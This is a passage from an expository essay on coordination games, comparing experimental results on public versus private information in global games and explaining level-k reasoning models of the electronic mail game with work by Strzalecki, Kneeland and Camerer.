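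According to the theory, this should matter a great deal. When everyone sees *Y*, there is a wide range in which either everybody or nobody could reasonably choose the risky option. With private numbers there is only one equilibrium, in which students switch to the risky option at a particular number. These are the average points at which it began to succeed in most of the sessions:

| Safe payment | Everyone sees *Y* | Private numbers | Equilibrium prediction for private numbers |
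|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40.5 | 44.2 | 41.8 |
| 50 | 52.8 | 54.7 | 66.0 |

Across all the sessions, public information lowered the students' switching point by about 2.5 points, which made a successful attack about 3 percentage points more likely. But groups with private numbers also coordinated, and when the safe payment was 50 they did so at much lower values of *Y* than the equilibrium allows. The published article likewise reports only small differences between public and private information.

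This result counts against the idea that coordination collapses as soon as common knowledge is missing, though it doesn't test the generals' handshake, because the students never exchanged messages. It also fits poorly with the butchers and bakers experiment, where the loudspeaker had a clear effect. One possible reason for the difference is that Heinemann and colleagues told their students after every round how many had chosen the risky option, so the students could learn from the results what they would otherwise have learned from a public announcement.

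### How many steps people reason

Many economists explain such results with *level-k models*. The levels count steps of reasoning, not levels of mutual knowledge. A level-0 player doesn't reason and may do anything. A level-1 player does whatever is best against level 0, a level-2 player does whatever is best against level 1, and so on.

Suppose that level-0 players of the electronic mail game always attack. With the payoffs and failure rate used above, players at higher levels attack as follows.

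| Level | A attacks once A's computer has sent | B attacks once B's computer has sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 message | 1 message |
| 2 | 2 messages | 1 message |
| 3 | 2 messages | 2 messages |
| 4 | 3 messages | 2 messages |
| 5 | 3 messages | 3 messages |

Everyone attacks eventually, but cleverer players wait for more messages. If players could reason without limit, they would wait forever, which is Rubinstein's result.

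Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, shows that the number of messages players need before attacking does not have to keep growing with their level. Suppose each player thinks it more than two-thirds likely that the other is at level 3 or lower, rather than assuming that the other is exactly one level below. Such a player attacks once there have been enough messages for an opponent at those levels to attack, however many steps of reasoning the player could take. Strzalecki proves that under fairly general assumptions of this kind, some finite number of messages is enough for players at every level, even if a few players can reason without limit.

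Kneeland (2016), in *Coordination under limited depth of reasoning*, applies models of limited reasoning to earlier experiments on coordinated attack. The models predict that people will switch to the risky option at a certain point, and that public and private information will have the effects that experimenters found. Equilibrium theory gets those effects wrong. In an experiment for a doctoral thesis, *Bounded rationality in games*, Kneeland found that no participant met all three conditions that together ensure a Nash equilibrium: being rational, believing that others are rational, and having consistent beliefs. Participants seemed to fail on consistency more than on rationality.

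Lederman takes the success of level-*k* models as a sign that people lack common knowledge of rationality, though he doesn't think it settles the matter. It is also unclear why people stop reasoning where they do. They may be unable to go further, but *Bounded Reasoning* (Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland 2016) points out that they may instead be able to and doubt that the other player is rational. Lederman's cautious players can reason through every level, so the second explanation fits them.

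Colin Camerer ran the experiment closest to the generals' situation, using a variant of the electronic mail game. Strzalecki reports that participants at first coordinated after a certain number of messages, consistent with the claim about seventeen messages. As they repeated the game, however, they waited for more and more messages until they could not coordinate at all. Strzalecki suggests that limited reasoning describes how people first play a game, while equilibrium better describes how they play after long practice. On that view, seventeen messages may be enough only for generals who are new to the problem.
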